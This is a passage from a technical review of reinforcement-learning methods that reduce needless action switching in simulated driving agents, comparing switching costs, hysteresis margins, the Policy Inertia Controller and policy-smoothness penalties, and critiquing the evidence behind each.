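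Another weakness of limiting the average is that the ratio counts necessary switches along with needless ones. An agent trained on both empty and busy roads could meet a limit of 0.10 by oscillating on the empty roads and switching too little in traffic. Separate limits for different traffic densities would help, as would limiting reversals instead of all switches.

### A margin added after training

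An engineer can also add hysteresis to a trained DQN agent without retraining it. The agent keeps its previous action unless the best action's Q-value exceeds the previous action's by more than a margin $d$.

With exact Q-values, this rule has a guarantee. Let $Q^*$ be the Q-values of the best policy, $V^*$ its return and $V^\rho$ the return under the rule, which takes action $\rho_i$ in state $s_i$. An identity that Mladenov and colleagues prove gives

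$$V^*(s) - V^\rho(s) = \mathbb{E}_\rho\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i\Big(\max_a Q^*(s_i,a) - Q^*(s_i,\rho_i)\Big)\right] \leq \frac{d}{1-\gamma}$$

The total loss is the discounted sum of the losses at each decision, none of which exceeds $d$. With $d = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total loss is at most 1 for a drive of any length, and at most about 0.33 for a drive of 40 decisions.

Even this loss may be too large for safety. If a crash reduces the return by 25, a loss of 1 is equivalent to raising the crash probability by 4 percentage points. The guarantee covers the average return, so it doesn't distinguish slightly slower driving from a rare collision.

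A neural network weakens the guarantee further, because the rule compares estimates. If every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value, an action that appears to be within $d$ of the best may really be worse by $d + 2\epsilon$. The bound becomes

$$\frac{d+2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.005$ and $d = 0.01$, it doubles from 1 to 2, and half of that comes from estimation errors that would affect the greedy agent too. If $d$ is at least $2\epsilon$, the margin prevents the agent from switching to an action that is truly worse than the one it leaves. But nobody knows $\epsilon$ for a real network, and it is probably largest in the dangerous situations that the agent rarely met in training.

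The margin usually has to be much smaller than the switching cost. Suppose the agent chooses directly between the left and right lanes, and the left lane always earns 0.02 more per step. Waiting one more step in the right lane loses only 0.02, so the original Q-values differ by 0.02. A margin of 0.05 therefore keeps the car in the right lane for good, which can reduce the return by up to 2. An agent trained with a switching cost of 0.05 moves left immediately, because it incurs the cost once and earns the extra 0.02 at every later step. In the Highway simulator, the margin should also apply to the targets rather than the labels, or it might make the agent repeat LANE_LEFT.

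*Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a penalty at a similar point in a system for crossing intersections. The system scores five manoeuvres, subtracts $\lambda$ from every score except that of the previous manoeuvre, and converts the results into probabilities. If the previous manoeuvre and one other have equal scores before the penalty, and the rest are much worse, a $\lambda$ of 1 lowers the probability of a switch from 50% to 27%, so an agent that sampled its actions would still switch often. A language model makes the final recommendation. The paper's example prompt includes the probabilities but not the previous manoeuvre, so the penalty may not prevent the model from switching.

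### The lane-change threshold in MOBIL

Traffic researchers gave simulated drivers a margin of this kind before deep reinforcement learning existed. The MOBIL model, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes", decides when a simulated car changes lane. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, describe its two conditions. The safety condition requires that the car behind in the new lane won't have to brake harder than a set limit. The incentive condition is

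$$\tilde a_c - a_c + p\,(\tilde a_n - a_n + \tilde a_o - a_o) > \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

Here $a$ is a car's acceleration if the lane change doesn't happen, and $\tilde a$ is its acceleration if it does. $c$, $n$ and $o$ mark the car changing lanes, its new follower and its old follower. The politeness factor $p$ sets how much weight the followers get. Treiber and Kesting explain that the threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ models inertia and prevents lane changes that offer only a marginal advantage.

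The other cars in the Highway simulator follow this model, according to the Farama Foundation's *Behavior* page. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* sets the threshold at 0.2 m/s², the politeness factor at 0 and the limit on the follower's braking at 2 m/s². Each car considers a lane change once a second. Once it starts one, it turns back only if another car close ahead is moving into the same lane. These rules protect the other cars against oscillation, but the learning agent has no such protection by default.

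MOBIL's threshold resembles the run-time margin more than the switching cost, because it applies to accelerations at one moment and doesn't account for how long the advantage will last. The threshold and the switching cost can still be similar in size. Under the default reward, a car that gains 0.2 m/s² by changing lane would offset a switching cost of 0.10 in about six seconds, if the advantage lasts that long.

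The model applies its threshold only to lane changes, so its cars can brake at any time without needing a minimum benefit. If a discrete-action agent receives the same penalty for every switch, the benefit of switching to braking has to outweigh that penalty. This is another reason not to penalize switches to SLOWER.

### Charging for the end of a longer behaviour

Harb and colleagues studied agents that choose between *options*, which are learned behaviours that each have their own policy and rule for when to stop. In their Atari experiments, agents with no penalty for switching soon ended every option after a single step, which made the options pointless.

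Their remedy was a *deliberation cost* $\eta$, which the agent pays whenever an option ends. The cost adds a margin to the stopping rule. Training makes an option last longer as long as

$$A(s,o) + \eta > 0$$

where $A(s,o)$ is the value of continuing option $o$ minus the value of choosing afresh. The agent therefore learns to keep an option that is slightly worse than the alternatives, and Harb and colleagues suggest that the margin can correct for errors in the value estimates. The table gives final scores for the version that counts only the immediate cost.

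| Game | No cost | $\eta = 0.01$ | $\eta = 0.02$ | $\eta = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 535 | 880 | 854 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 4,700 | 5,400 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 395 | 421 | 430 | 363 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 19,805 | 20,100 | 13,490 |

A switching penalty of 0.02 gave the best score in all four games, and raising it to 0.03 lowered the score in each. When the agent also took future penalties into account, the scores were much more erratic. In Asterix the score was 700 at a penalty of 0.010, 8,700 at 0.025 and 2,450 at 0.030. Some of these jumps may be chance, since the table doesn't show how much scores varied between training runs, but they are a good reason to test several values.

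An agent that keeps the same option can still change its action at every step, because the option's policy chooses the actions. For example, a driving agent could keep an overtaking option for ten seconds and alternate between FASTER and SLOWER throughout.

### How a cost changes the action gap

Mladenov and colleagues studied recommender systems, where a user's satisfaction changes slowly and each recommendation hardly affects it. The action gaps are therefore tiny, and errors in the estimated state can easily hide them. Their method, *advantage amplification*, widens the gaps by making the agent commit to its actions, either by holding each action for a fixed time or by adding a switching cost.

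The two-lane example shows how a switching penalty does this. Without a penalty, the gap in favour of the left lane is 0.02. With a penalty of 0.05, the gap is about 0.12 for an agent already in the left lane, because moving right would incur the penalty twice, once to leave and once to return. For an agent in the right lane, the gap is still just under 0.02. The penalty makes it much easier for the agent to stay in the left lane but doesn't help it move there, and a network with large errors may leave the car in the wrong lane.

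For tasks with two actions, Mladenov and colleagues prove that a state with a large enough original gap has a gap of at least twice the switching cost in the penalised problem. They also bound the lost return, but the bound depends on how much an optimal Q-value can change in one step, which can be very large when another car cuts in. They point out that an agent in the middle of a fixed hold can't react to such an event. An agent with a switching cost can react if the event makes another action better by more than the cost.

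But the fixed hold did better in their experiments. They simulated a user and trained ten policies for each setting, varying the noise in the estimated satisfaction. Holding each recommendation for three or five steps almost doubled the return at best. Switching costs of 1, 2 and 3 brought smaller gains, and policies with too high a cost did worse than those without one. Mladenov and colleagues suspect that the hold did better partly because it produced more useful training data. The simulated user never changed suddenly, so the experiments didn't test the main advantage of a switching cost for driving.

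### A cost that depends on the alternatives

A constant cost can be too low in one situation and too high in another. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, replace it with one that depends on the state and the current option:

$$C(s,o) = \max\Big\{0,\; Q(s,o) - \max_{o' \neq o} Q(s,o')\Big\}$$

The penalty for leaving an option is large when that option is clearly the best and zero when another is at least as good. The agent can't learn this penalty by maximising its return, because a penalty can only lower the return, so the agent would always set it to zero. A separate part of the training therefore fits the penalty to the formula.

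The method, OC², was tested in a grid of four connected rooms. Every method was trained with ten random seeds and tested for 100 episodes per seed, and every test episode reached the goal. The table gives averages per episode, except for the last column, which gives the average number of steps an option lasted.

| Method | Steps to the goal | Switches | Option length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 26.6 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
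| Constant cost, 0.005 | 33.0 | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Constant cost, 0.01 | 30.2 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Cost that falls as the option lasts | 68.7 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
| OC² | 19.1 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The agent that switched least took by far the longest route, because it stayed with options that no longer helped. OC² found the shortest routes, which is the main reason it made fewer switches. It still switched about once every four steps, nearly the same rate as without a penalty for switching.

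In the second task, an agent steers a ball around obstacles to a goal, which Ammoura and colleagues moved after 250 training episodes. Over the next ten episodes, OC² reached the new goal in 52% of attempts, compared with 18% for a constant cost and 15% for the duration-based cost. The standard deviations between seeds were 27 to 38 percentage points, so this is only moderate evidence that OC² adapts faster than the other two. Ammoura and colleagues didn't include an agent without a cost, so the experiment doesn't test whether OC² adapts faster than an agent that switches freely.

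OC² is poorly suited to reducing action oscillation. Its penalty for switching is close to zero when two options have nearly equal values, which is when a driving agent switches needlessly. A constant penalty still discourages switching in those cases. OC² may still be useful for preventing the agent from keeping an action for too long. Adding a small constant to its penalty might provide both benefits, but Ammoura and colleagues didn't test this.

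### How a switching cost can backfire

The most obvious failure is an agent that never changes lane, which can happen even when the penalty $c$ is low enough for lane changes to increase the total reward. Early in training, an agent that picks among five actions at random switches at 80% of its decisions, so a penalty of 0.05 per switch lowers its reward by 0.04 per step on average. It learns that switching reduces its reward long before it learns how to overtake. Starting with $c$ at zero and raising it gradually gives the agent time to discover useful manoeuvres first. A test with a slow lorry ahead and an empty lane beside it can detect this failure, which the oscillation ratio can't.

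Sparse rewards make the problem worse. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its exit after 100 steps and nothing before that. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward is worth 0.37 at the start. If the route takes 20 evenly spaced switches, each with a penalty of 0.05, the discounted penalties total about 0.65, so the best policy is to keep one action and miss the exit. The engineer would have to lower the penalty or add rewards for progress toward the exit.

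A switching penalty can't remove switching that the action list makes unavoidable. When the Highway agent follows the lorry travelling at 27 m/s, the penalty only makes it hold each target speed for longer. The gap to the lorry would grow by 12 metres during six seconds at 25 m/s, then shrink by 12 metres during four seconds at 30 m/s.

Any penalty for switching also changes the agent's objective, so engineers should compare policies on the original reward, without the penalty. A penalty that suits one road can be wrong for another. In experiments by Chen, Tang and colleagues, a penalty of 0.05 helped in one Highway task but made things worse in another.

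A different change to the reward is sometimes enough. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), simulated cars got stuck in endless lane changes when the neighbouring lanes were empty. The researchers added a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane and tuned its size until the cars behaved reasonably. This reward makes one of several equally good lanes preferable, but it doesn't discourage alternating between speeds. The Highway simulator's default reward for keeping right is worth only about 0.02 per step for each lane, so a network with errors larger than that can still misjudge which lane is better.

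## Learning when to repeat the last action

Chen and colleagues object to switching costs because the engineer has to tune the penalty for each task without knowing how smooth the result will be. Their *Policy Inertia Controller* (PIC) leaves the reward unchanged and adds a network that uses the current state and the previous action to set the probability of repeating that action. Unlike FiGAR and TempoRL, which commit to a number of steps in advance, PIC decides again at every step.

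### Mixing the old action with a new choice

Chen and colleagues call the underlying policy the *policy core*. The controller combines it with the previous action to form the *mixed policy*:

$$\pi(a \mid s_t,a_{t-1}) = \mu(s_t,a_{t-1})\,\delta_{a_{t-1}}(a) + \big(1-\mu(s_t,a_{t-1})\big)\,\pi^{\text{core}}(a \mid s_t)$$

Here $\delta_{a_{t-1}}(a)$ is 1 for the previous action and 0 for every other action, and $\mu$ is the *inertia weight*, between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent repeats the previous action with probability $\mu$ and otherwise draws an action from the core, which may also pick the previous action.

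Suppose the traffic is steady and the core picks FASTER with probability 0.6 and IDLE with probability 0.4. On its own, the core switches actions at 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of steps. With a constant inertia weight of 0.8, the agent uses the core's choice at only a fifth of steps, so it switches at 0.2 × 48% = 9.6% of steps. The agent still picks FASTER 60% of the time, but each run of the same action lasts about ten steps instead of two.

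The formula describes an agent that samples its actions. Under greedy execution, the agent switches from the previous action $b$ to another action $a$ only if

$$\pi^{\text{core}}(a \mid s_t) - \pi^{\text{core}}(b \mid s_t) > \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

The weight then acts as a hysteresis margin on the core's probabilities. In the example, any weight above about 0.17 stops the switching. At a weight of 0.5 or more, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the agent can't switch however high a probability the core gives another action. Training this controller with sampling and then turning sampling off could therefore leave the car repeating one action.

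### How late the car can brake

Suppose a hazard appears and the core now picks SLOWER every time, but the inertia weight wrongly stays at 0.8. At each decision, the car has only a 20% chance of starting to brake. The average number of unwanted repetitions is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} k\,\mu^k(1-\mu) = \frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4$$

At the simulator's default of one decision per second, the car brakes four seconds late on average. At 25 m/s, it travels 100 metres in that time, and it may be accelerating if the repeated action is FASTER.

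| Inertia weight | Average delay in steps | Chance that the car still isn't braking after three decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 73% |

A well-trained controller lowers the weight when it detects the hazard, which keeps the delay short. But the weight comes from a neural network, so it may also be wrong in rare, dangerous situations. An engineer can limit the delay by capping the weight, although a cap of 0.2 would reduce the switching in the example only from 48% to 38%. The engineer can also have the car carry out SLOWER at once whenever the core picks it. This works best with a greedy core, because a core that samples will sometimes pick SLOWER for no reason.

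### Training the core and the controller together

Standard policy iteration alternates between estimating a policy's values and using them to improve the policy. Chen and colleagues' *nested policy iteration* runs two such loops. The inner loop evaluates and improves the core. The outer loop evaluates the mixed policy and improves it by changing only the inertia weight.

They considered training the controller as a separate policy whose action is the weight, but saw two problems. The weight affects the car only indirectly, so the training signal would be weak and noisy. The core also keeps changing, so the controller's environment would keep changing too. They therefore evaluate the mixed policy as a whole.

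Their practical algorithm, *Nested Soft Actor-Critic* (NSAC), uses discrete SAC for both loops:

1. The agent draws an action from the mixed policy. It stores the state, the previous action, the new action, the reward and the next state in the replay memory. At the start of a drive, a placeholder stands in for the previous action.
2. After every two steps on the Highway tasks, it takes a random batch of 64 stored examples and moves the core's Q-values towards

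$$y^{\text{core}} = r_t + \gamma\sum_a \pi^{\text{core}}(a \mid s_{t+1})\Big[Q^{\text{core}}(s_{t+1},a) - \alpha^{\text{core}}\log\pi^{\text{core}}(a \mid s_{t+1})\Big]$$

3. It updates the core's action probabilities as in ordinary discrete SAC.
4. It moves the mixed policy's Q-values, which also depend on the previous action, towards

$$y = r_t + \gamma\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_{t+1},a_t)\Big[Q(s_{t+1},a_t,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a \mid s_{t+1},a_t)\Big]$$

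5. It keeps the core fixed and adjusts the controller's network to reduce

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t,a_{t-1})\Big[\alpha\log\pi(a \mid s_t,a_{t-1}) - Q(s_t,a_{t-1},a)\Big]$$

The two temperatures, $\alpha^{\text{core}}$ and $\alpha$, are separate settings. Both loops calculate their targets with slowly changing copies of their Q-networks, which keeps training stable.

The core's target is calculated as if the core will choose the next action, even though the controller may repeat the last one. This can be dangerous in the Highway simulator, where repeating LANE_LEFT can move the car across a second lane. The core may choose LANE_LEFT based on the value of following it with IDLE, but the controller may repeat LANE_LEFT instead. The mixed policy's Q-values can reflect this danger, but only the controller is trained on them.

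Anyone who rebuilds the method also has to decide how to convert the controller's output into a weight between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues list tanh as the output function, which gives values from −1 to 1, but they don't explain the conversion.

### Where the incentive to repeat comes from

Neither loop penalises switching, so the controller learns to repeat an action only if this raises the mixed policy's own objective. Ignoring the entropy bonus, the objective changes with the weight at the rate

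$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\mu}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s,b)\,Q(s,b,a) = Q(s,b,b) - \sum_a \pi^{\text{core}}(a \mid s)\,Q(s,b,a)$$

where $b$ is the previous action. The weight rises if repeating $b$ is worth more than an average draw from the core. Suppose FASTER is worth 0.04 more than IDLE. A core with a temperature of 0.1 then picks FASTER about 60% of the time. After FASTER, repeating it is worth 0.016 more than consulting the core. After IDLE, repeating it is worth 0.024 less. The controller therefore learns to hold the better action and let go of the worse one.

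This corrects the core's randomness, which comes largely from its temperature. On the Highway tasks, Chen and colleagues set the temperature at 0.1 for the core but only 0.01 for the mixed policy. At 0.01, the best probability for FASTER in this example is 98%, which the controller can reach by setting the weight to about 0.96 after FASTER and zero after IDLE.

If both loops used the same temperature and the core were perfectly trained, the controller could not improve the shared objective. The core would already maximise it, and any repetition the core would not have chosen would lower it.

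A plain SAC agent trained at a temperature of 0.01 would also pick FASTER 98% of the time, without any controller. The table gives the expected share of steps on which the agent switches actions in a steady state with two good actions. These figures are calculations, not measurements by Chen and colleagues, and they assume exact value estimates and the same action gap at every temperature.

| Action gap | SAC at 0.1 | SAC at 0.01 | Core at 0.1 with a controller at 0.01 |
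|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 50% | 47% | 43% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 21% | 20% |
| 0.04 | 48% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

In this simple case, lowering SAC's temperature removes almost as much switching as adding the controller. Neither helps much when the action gap is 0.005, because the entropy bonus then favors continuing to choose almost at random. A penalty for switching still discourages needless changes at that gap.

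The controller may do more when the core is imperfect, because its own value estimates can correct some of the core's errors. It also receives the previous action, which the core doesn't. Only an experiment can show how much these advantages help.

### What the theorems guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that, for any core, some choice of inertia weights gives a mixed policy with an action oscillation ratio no higher than the core's and a return no lower. A weight of zero in every state already satisfies the theorem, because the mixed policy is then identical to the core.

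Their proof goes slightly further by setting the weight above zero only in states where repeating the last action would improve both smoothness and return. Repeating improves return only if the last action is worth more than the average action drawn from the core. This is often true when the core samples its actions, as in the example with FASTER, but never when it always takes the truly best action, since nothing is worth more. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement for a core that always takes the best action, and it doesn't show that training will find useful weights for other cores.

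Nested policy iteration needs a further result, because an improvement to the core could make the mixed policy worse. Lemma 3.1 rules this out if the weight in every state satisfies

$$\mu \leq \frac{\min_{s,a}\big(Q^{\text{core}}_{\text{new}}(s,a) - Q^{\text{core}}_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big)}{N\,C_0\sum_{t}t\,\gamma^t}, \qquad N \geq 4$$

The numerator is the smallest improvement in any of the core's Q-values. $C_0$ is an upper limit on how much better one action can be than a policy's average choice. The mixed policy's Q-values then rise by at least $1-4/N$ times the smallest improvement.

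This limit is very strict. For a drive of 25 decisions with $\gamma = 0.99$, the sum in the denominator is about 274. If every Q-value rises by at least 0.1 and $C_0$ is 1, the largest weight the lemma allows is about 0.00009. That weight would reduce switching in the earlier example from 48% to 47.996%. At that weight, $N$ is 4, so the lemma guarantees no improvement. To guarantee half of the core's improvement, $N$ must be 8, which halves the permitted weight.

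The limit can also be zero. If an action is certain to end the drive, its Q-value is just the reward for that step, and no change to the core can raise it, so the smallest improvement over all states and actions is zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the weight has to be small, but in their example drive it is at least 0.5 when the controller prevents a needless lane change.

The final result, Theorem 3.2, combines these improvements to show that the mixed policy never gets worse during training. The theorems explain the design, but they don't cover the algorithm that Chen and colleagues tested. Theorem 3.2 requires both loops to optimize the same objective, whereas NSAC gives them different temperatures. NSAC also makes one small update at a time instead of estimating each policy's values until they converge, as nested policy iteration does.

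### Results on driving tasks and games

Chen and colleagues compared NSAC with DQN and discrete SAC on four Highway tasks. The Farama Foundation describes two of them as crossing a junction without traffic lights (Intersection) and overtaking on a road with oncoming traffic (Two-Way). The reward settings differed widely.

| Task | Vehicles in testing | Collision | Main rewards | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
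| Lane Change | 45 | −1 | 0.4 for high speed | 70 s |
| Merge | 6 to 12 | −1 | 0.2 for high speed, 0.1 for the right-hand lane | 25 s |
| Intersection | 10 | 0 | 5 for arriving | 25 s |
| Two-Way | 10 | 0 | 0.8 for high speed, 0.2 for the left-hand lane | 25 s |

They also used the Atari games MsPacman, SpaceInvaders, Qbert and JamesBond, in which the agent's only input is the screen. They trained each method with five random seeds.

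NSAC had a lower action oscillation ratio than DQN and SAC on all eight tasks, and the difference from SAC was especially large. Returns were similar. Chen and colleagues published these results only as training curves, so it is hard to tell how large the reductions were or whether any small losses of return were real.

Four further comparisons used one or two of the driving tasks:

- **Repeating actions.** They let DQN and SAC choose a duration of 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps along with each action. In Intersection and Two-Way, this reduced oscillation somewhat, but the agents earned less than NSAC after the same number of simulator steps. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to slower learning, since each long repetition produces only one training example. The longest hold may also have been a poor choice, because at one decision per second it lasts a third of a 25-second drive.
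- **Penalising switches.** They trained all three methods with a penalty of 0.05 for each change of action and tested them on the original reward. The penalty reduced oscillation for all three in Two-Way but was counterproductive in Intersection. They suspect that it drew the agents into poor habits because the only reward there comes on arrival. Even an agent that changed its action at all 25 decisions would have paid only 1.25 of the 5 it could earn. The harm more likely came early in training, when the car rarely arrives.
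- **Busier traffic.** When they doubled the number of vehicles in Two-Way, NSAC's reduction in oscillation was much larger.
- **A minimum weight.** In the busier version of Two-Way, they kept the inertia weight from falling below a set minimum. A high minimum reduced oscillation substantially but also lowered the return, and they obtained better results with a low one. Any minimum also builds in a delay. With a minimum of 0.5, even a perfectly trained controller brakes at least one step late on average.

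### Weaknesses in the comparison

The most serious weakness is that the SAC baseline and the mixed policy used different temperatures. SAC used 0.1 on every task, while the mixed policy used 0.01 on the Highway tasks and 0.0001 on the Atari games. When Chen and colleagues lowered the mixed policy's temperature in Two-Way, the average inertia weight rose and oscillation fell. They report no SAC run at the lower temperature, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the controller from that of a less random policy.

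It is also unclear how they chose actions in the test drives. Always taking SAC's most probable action would have removed the switches caused only by sampling. For DQN, they lowered the share of random actions from 100% to 10% during training but don't say whether they turned off the remaining 10% for testing. If they left it on, even a DQN agent that always preferred the same one of five actions would have switched actions at about 15% of its steps.

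SAC was a weak baseline. Asad and colleagues improved its Atari scores and built related methods that performed robustly on those games with no entropy bonus, so a stronger baseline might have needed far less randomness. Matching the 2019 version's return is therefore limited evidence that smoother behaviour does not reduce performance.

The switching-penalty comparison may also have been unfair, because Chen and colleagues describe giving the previous action to the controller and the mixed policy's Q-network, but not to the DQN or SAC networks. They also report only one penalty size.

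For a driving agent, the most important missing result is the collision rate, because agents with similar returns could have crashed different numbers of times. In Intersection, a car earns zero whether it crashes or waits at the junction until time runs out. In Two-Way, an agent that crashes loses only the rewards it would have collected afterwards, assuming the crash ends the drive.

An example from Chen and colleagues illustrates this concern. In a frame from a Two-Way drive, the core favoured slowing down, but the controller kept the car accelerating. They present this as a successful correction of a needless switch. They may be right, but they give neither the distance to the other vehicles nor the outcome of braking from the same state, so a reader can't tell whether overriding the core was useful or dangerous.

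A fairer test would run SAC at both temperatures, with and without sampling, and include a mixed policy with a constant inertia weight. Comparing the controller with this policy would show whether it has learned when to repeat an action or simply repeats more often. The test should also expose every version to sudden hazards and record the inertia weight and braking delay each time.

### Later work on repeating or choosing again

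No one appears to have independently replicated these results or used the controller as a baseline for a later discrete-action method. Chen and colleagues wrote that they would release their code soon, but no public version seems to exist. The closest evidence comes from agents that set continuous commands.

Yu, Xu and Zhang (2021), in *TAAC*, criticise the controller for deciding whether to repeat the last action before the core's new action is known. Suppose the last action was IDLE, and the core is equally likely to draw SLOWER, which is needed, or LANE_RIGHT, which is not. The controller has to give repeating IDLE the same weight in both cases, so a weight of 0.8 blocks each new action four times out of five.

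In Yu and colleagues' method, the policy first proposes an action $\hat a$, and the agent then compares it with the previous action $b$. It accepts the proposal with probability

$$\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,\hat a)/\alpha\big)}{\exp\big(Q(s,\hat a)/\alpha\big)+\exp\big(Q(s,b)/\alpha\big)}$$

If SLOWER is worth 0.1 more than IDLE and LANE_RIGHT is worth 0.02 less, then at a temperature of 0.01 the agent accepts SLOWER with a probability of over 99.9% and LANE_RIGHT with a probability of 12%. If a proposed action is worth the same as IDLE, the agent accepts it half the time, so near-ties still cause some switching.

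Yu and colleagues tested SAC-Hybrid, a design related to the Policy Inertia Controller, but not the controller itself. Both decide whether to repeat the last action without seeing the new one. Across 14 tasks, SAC-Hybrid averaged 0.69, plain SAC 0.68 and TAAC 0.96, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best method on each task gets 1. SAC-Hybrid did badly on three of the tasks because it repeated its actions far too often.

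The order was different on the one driving task, in CARLA, where SAC-Hybrid scored 1.00, TAAC 0.97 and SAC 0.88. With only three seeds per method, the difference between the first two could easily be chance. The result doesn't suggest that deciding in advance makes an agent drive worse, but the scores measure return, not smoothness.

In *Select before Act*, Nie, Fu and Gao (2025) let an agent repeat some of its commands while changing others, so a robot can hold one joint steady while moving another. On five tasks, they compared how much the commands of different methods changed on average from one step to the next. UTE, which decides in advance how long to repeat an action, made a new choice only every 3.7 steps, but its commands fluctuated 13% more than plain SAC's. Their own method made new choices about as rarely, but its commands fluctuated 15% less than SAC's and it had the highest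 average return. Repeating more often therefore doesn't guarantee smoother control, because the remaining changes can be larger. For a car that chooses its lane and speed separately, their approach suggests using two inertia weights, so that the car can brake immediately without changing its choice of lane.

The Policy Inertia Controller has no setting for how much return an engineer is willing to give up for smoothness. Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Like RL*, make this choice explicit for agents that shake and spin needlessly in 3D games. Their method minimises a cost for such behaviour while keeping the return above a threshold, which they suggest setting at 80% of the best return achieved without the cost. The weight of the penalty is

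$$W \cdot \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{V_{\text{avg}}-V_{\text{th}}}{h}\right)$$

where $W$ is the largest weight allowed, $V_{\text{avg}}$ is the recent average return, $V_{\text{th}}$ is the threshold and $h$ controls how gradually the penalty takes effect. With a threshold of 20 and $h = 1$, the agent faces less than 1% of the full penalty at a return of 15, half of it at 20 and over 99% at 25. It can therefore learn the task before it learns to behave calmly, which avoids the problem of an agent that stops changing lane early in training.

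Ho and colleagues report far less shaking and spinning at about the same level of performance. But a threshold on return would be a poor safeguard for a car. A policy that earns nothing on one drive in five because it crashes at the start can still reach 80% of the best return.

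## Training the network to respond alike in similar states

The Policy Inertia Controller adds a second network that can override the first. An engineer can instead train the policy network to give similar outputs in similar states, which is called *policy smoothness*. Nearly all research on this approach concerns continuous commands such as a steering angle, where similar outputs mean similar movements. When the agent picks from a list of actions, similar outputs lead to similar movements much less reliably, and a car can keep switching actions even if its network is very smooth.

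### Penalising the network instead of the reward

In *Improving temporal smoothness of deterministic reinforcement learning policies with continuous actions*, De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen trained five policies to overtake a slower car on a simulated three-lane motorway. The policies differed only in their random seeds, and each set a target speed and a target sideways position. All five learned to overtake, but only two did so smoothly. In the other three, the target position oscillated rapidly, and such oscillations could appear or disappear within a few training episodes.

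A penalty in the reward, like the switching cost, affects the policy only indirectly, because the critic first has to learn how the penalty depends on the state and the action. De Cooman and colleagues point out that the critic may never learn this accurately, so they add the penalty to the actor's loss, where it acts directly on the network's outputs. That loss also includes the Q-values, which scale with the rewards, so the same penalty weight has less effect when rewards are larger. They therefore recommend rescaling the rewards first.

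Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, penalise the worst case. For each state $s$, training searches for the small change in the state that alters the policy most:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\max_{\|\tilde s - s\|\leq\epsilon} D_J\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big)\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed, and the Jeffreys divergence $D_J$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For a critic, the penalty is the largest value of $(Q(s,a)-Q(\tilde s,a))^2$. Searching for this maximum takes extra computation at every update. Shen and colleagues wanted agents that learn from less data and tolerate measurement errors. Mysore and colleagues note that Shen's team did not measure whether its policies became smoother.

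CAPS, the penalty that Mysore and colleagues developed, replaces the search with a random sample and adds a second term for consecutive states. Training maximises

$$J - \lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\| - \lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\|, \qquad \bar s_t \sim \mathcal{N}(s_t,\sigma)$$

where $J$ is the usual objective, $\pi(s)$ is the command in state $s$, and $\bar s_t$ is a copy of the state with random noise. The weights $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_S$ set the strength of the two penalties. Mysore and colleagues tested the terms separately on a real drone, against an earlier controller whose designers had tuned its reward for smoothness.

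| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Motor current (amps) | Smoothness score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned reward | 5.2 | 22.9 | 4.3 |
| Consecutive states only | 7.8 | 7.6 | 1.10 |
| Nearby states only | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| Both (CAPS) | 9.3 | 4.9 | 0.16 |

With both penalties, the current fell by almost 80% and the tracking error rose by almost 80%. Mysore and colleagues considered the error acceptable for flight, but a car that follows its commands less closely might not be acceptable in a narrow lane.

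Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, argues that CAPS can smooth too much, because linking each command to the next pushes the policy towards one constant command. His method draws nearby states from a box whose size depends on how far the state moves in one step:

$$\tilde s = s + u\,(s'-s)$$

where $u$ is a random number, roughly between −1 and 1, for each component of the state. If a lorry ahead comes 5 metres closer during a step, the box extends 5 metres either way. The penalty on the policy is

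$$\frac{\lambda}{D(s,\tilde s)}\cdot\frac12\sum_a\Big(\sqrt{\pi(a\mid s)}-\sqrt{\pi(a\mid\tilde s)}\Big)^2$$

for a list of actions, with an integral in place of the sum for continuous ones. $D$ is the distance from $s$ relative to the size of the step, plus a small constant, so the penalty is strongest for the closest states. A similar term smooths the value estimates, although leaving it out made little difference in Kobayashi's tests.

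On four simulated robot tasks with noisy measurements, L2C2 matched or beat the return of an agent without a penalty, while CAPS lost at least half of the return on every task. On a four-legged robot, CAPS reduced the average change in command from 0.635 to 0.002, so the robot had almost stopped reacting. Kobayashi used the same CAPS settings for every task, whereas Mysore and colleagues had tuned theirs. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that an untuned penalty is dangerous than that L2C2 is the better method. Kobayashi writes that L2C2 also suits Q-learning with discrete actions, but he didn't test it there.

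### Networks with bounded sensitivity

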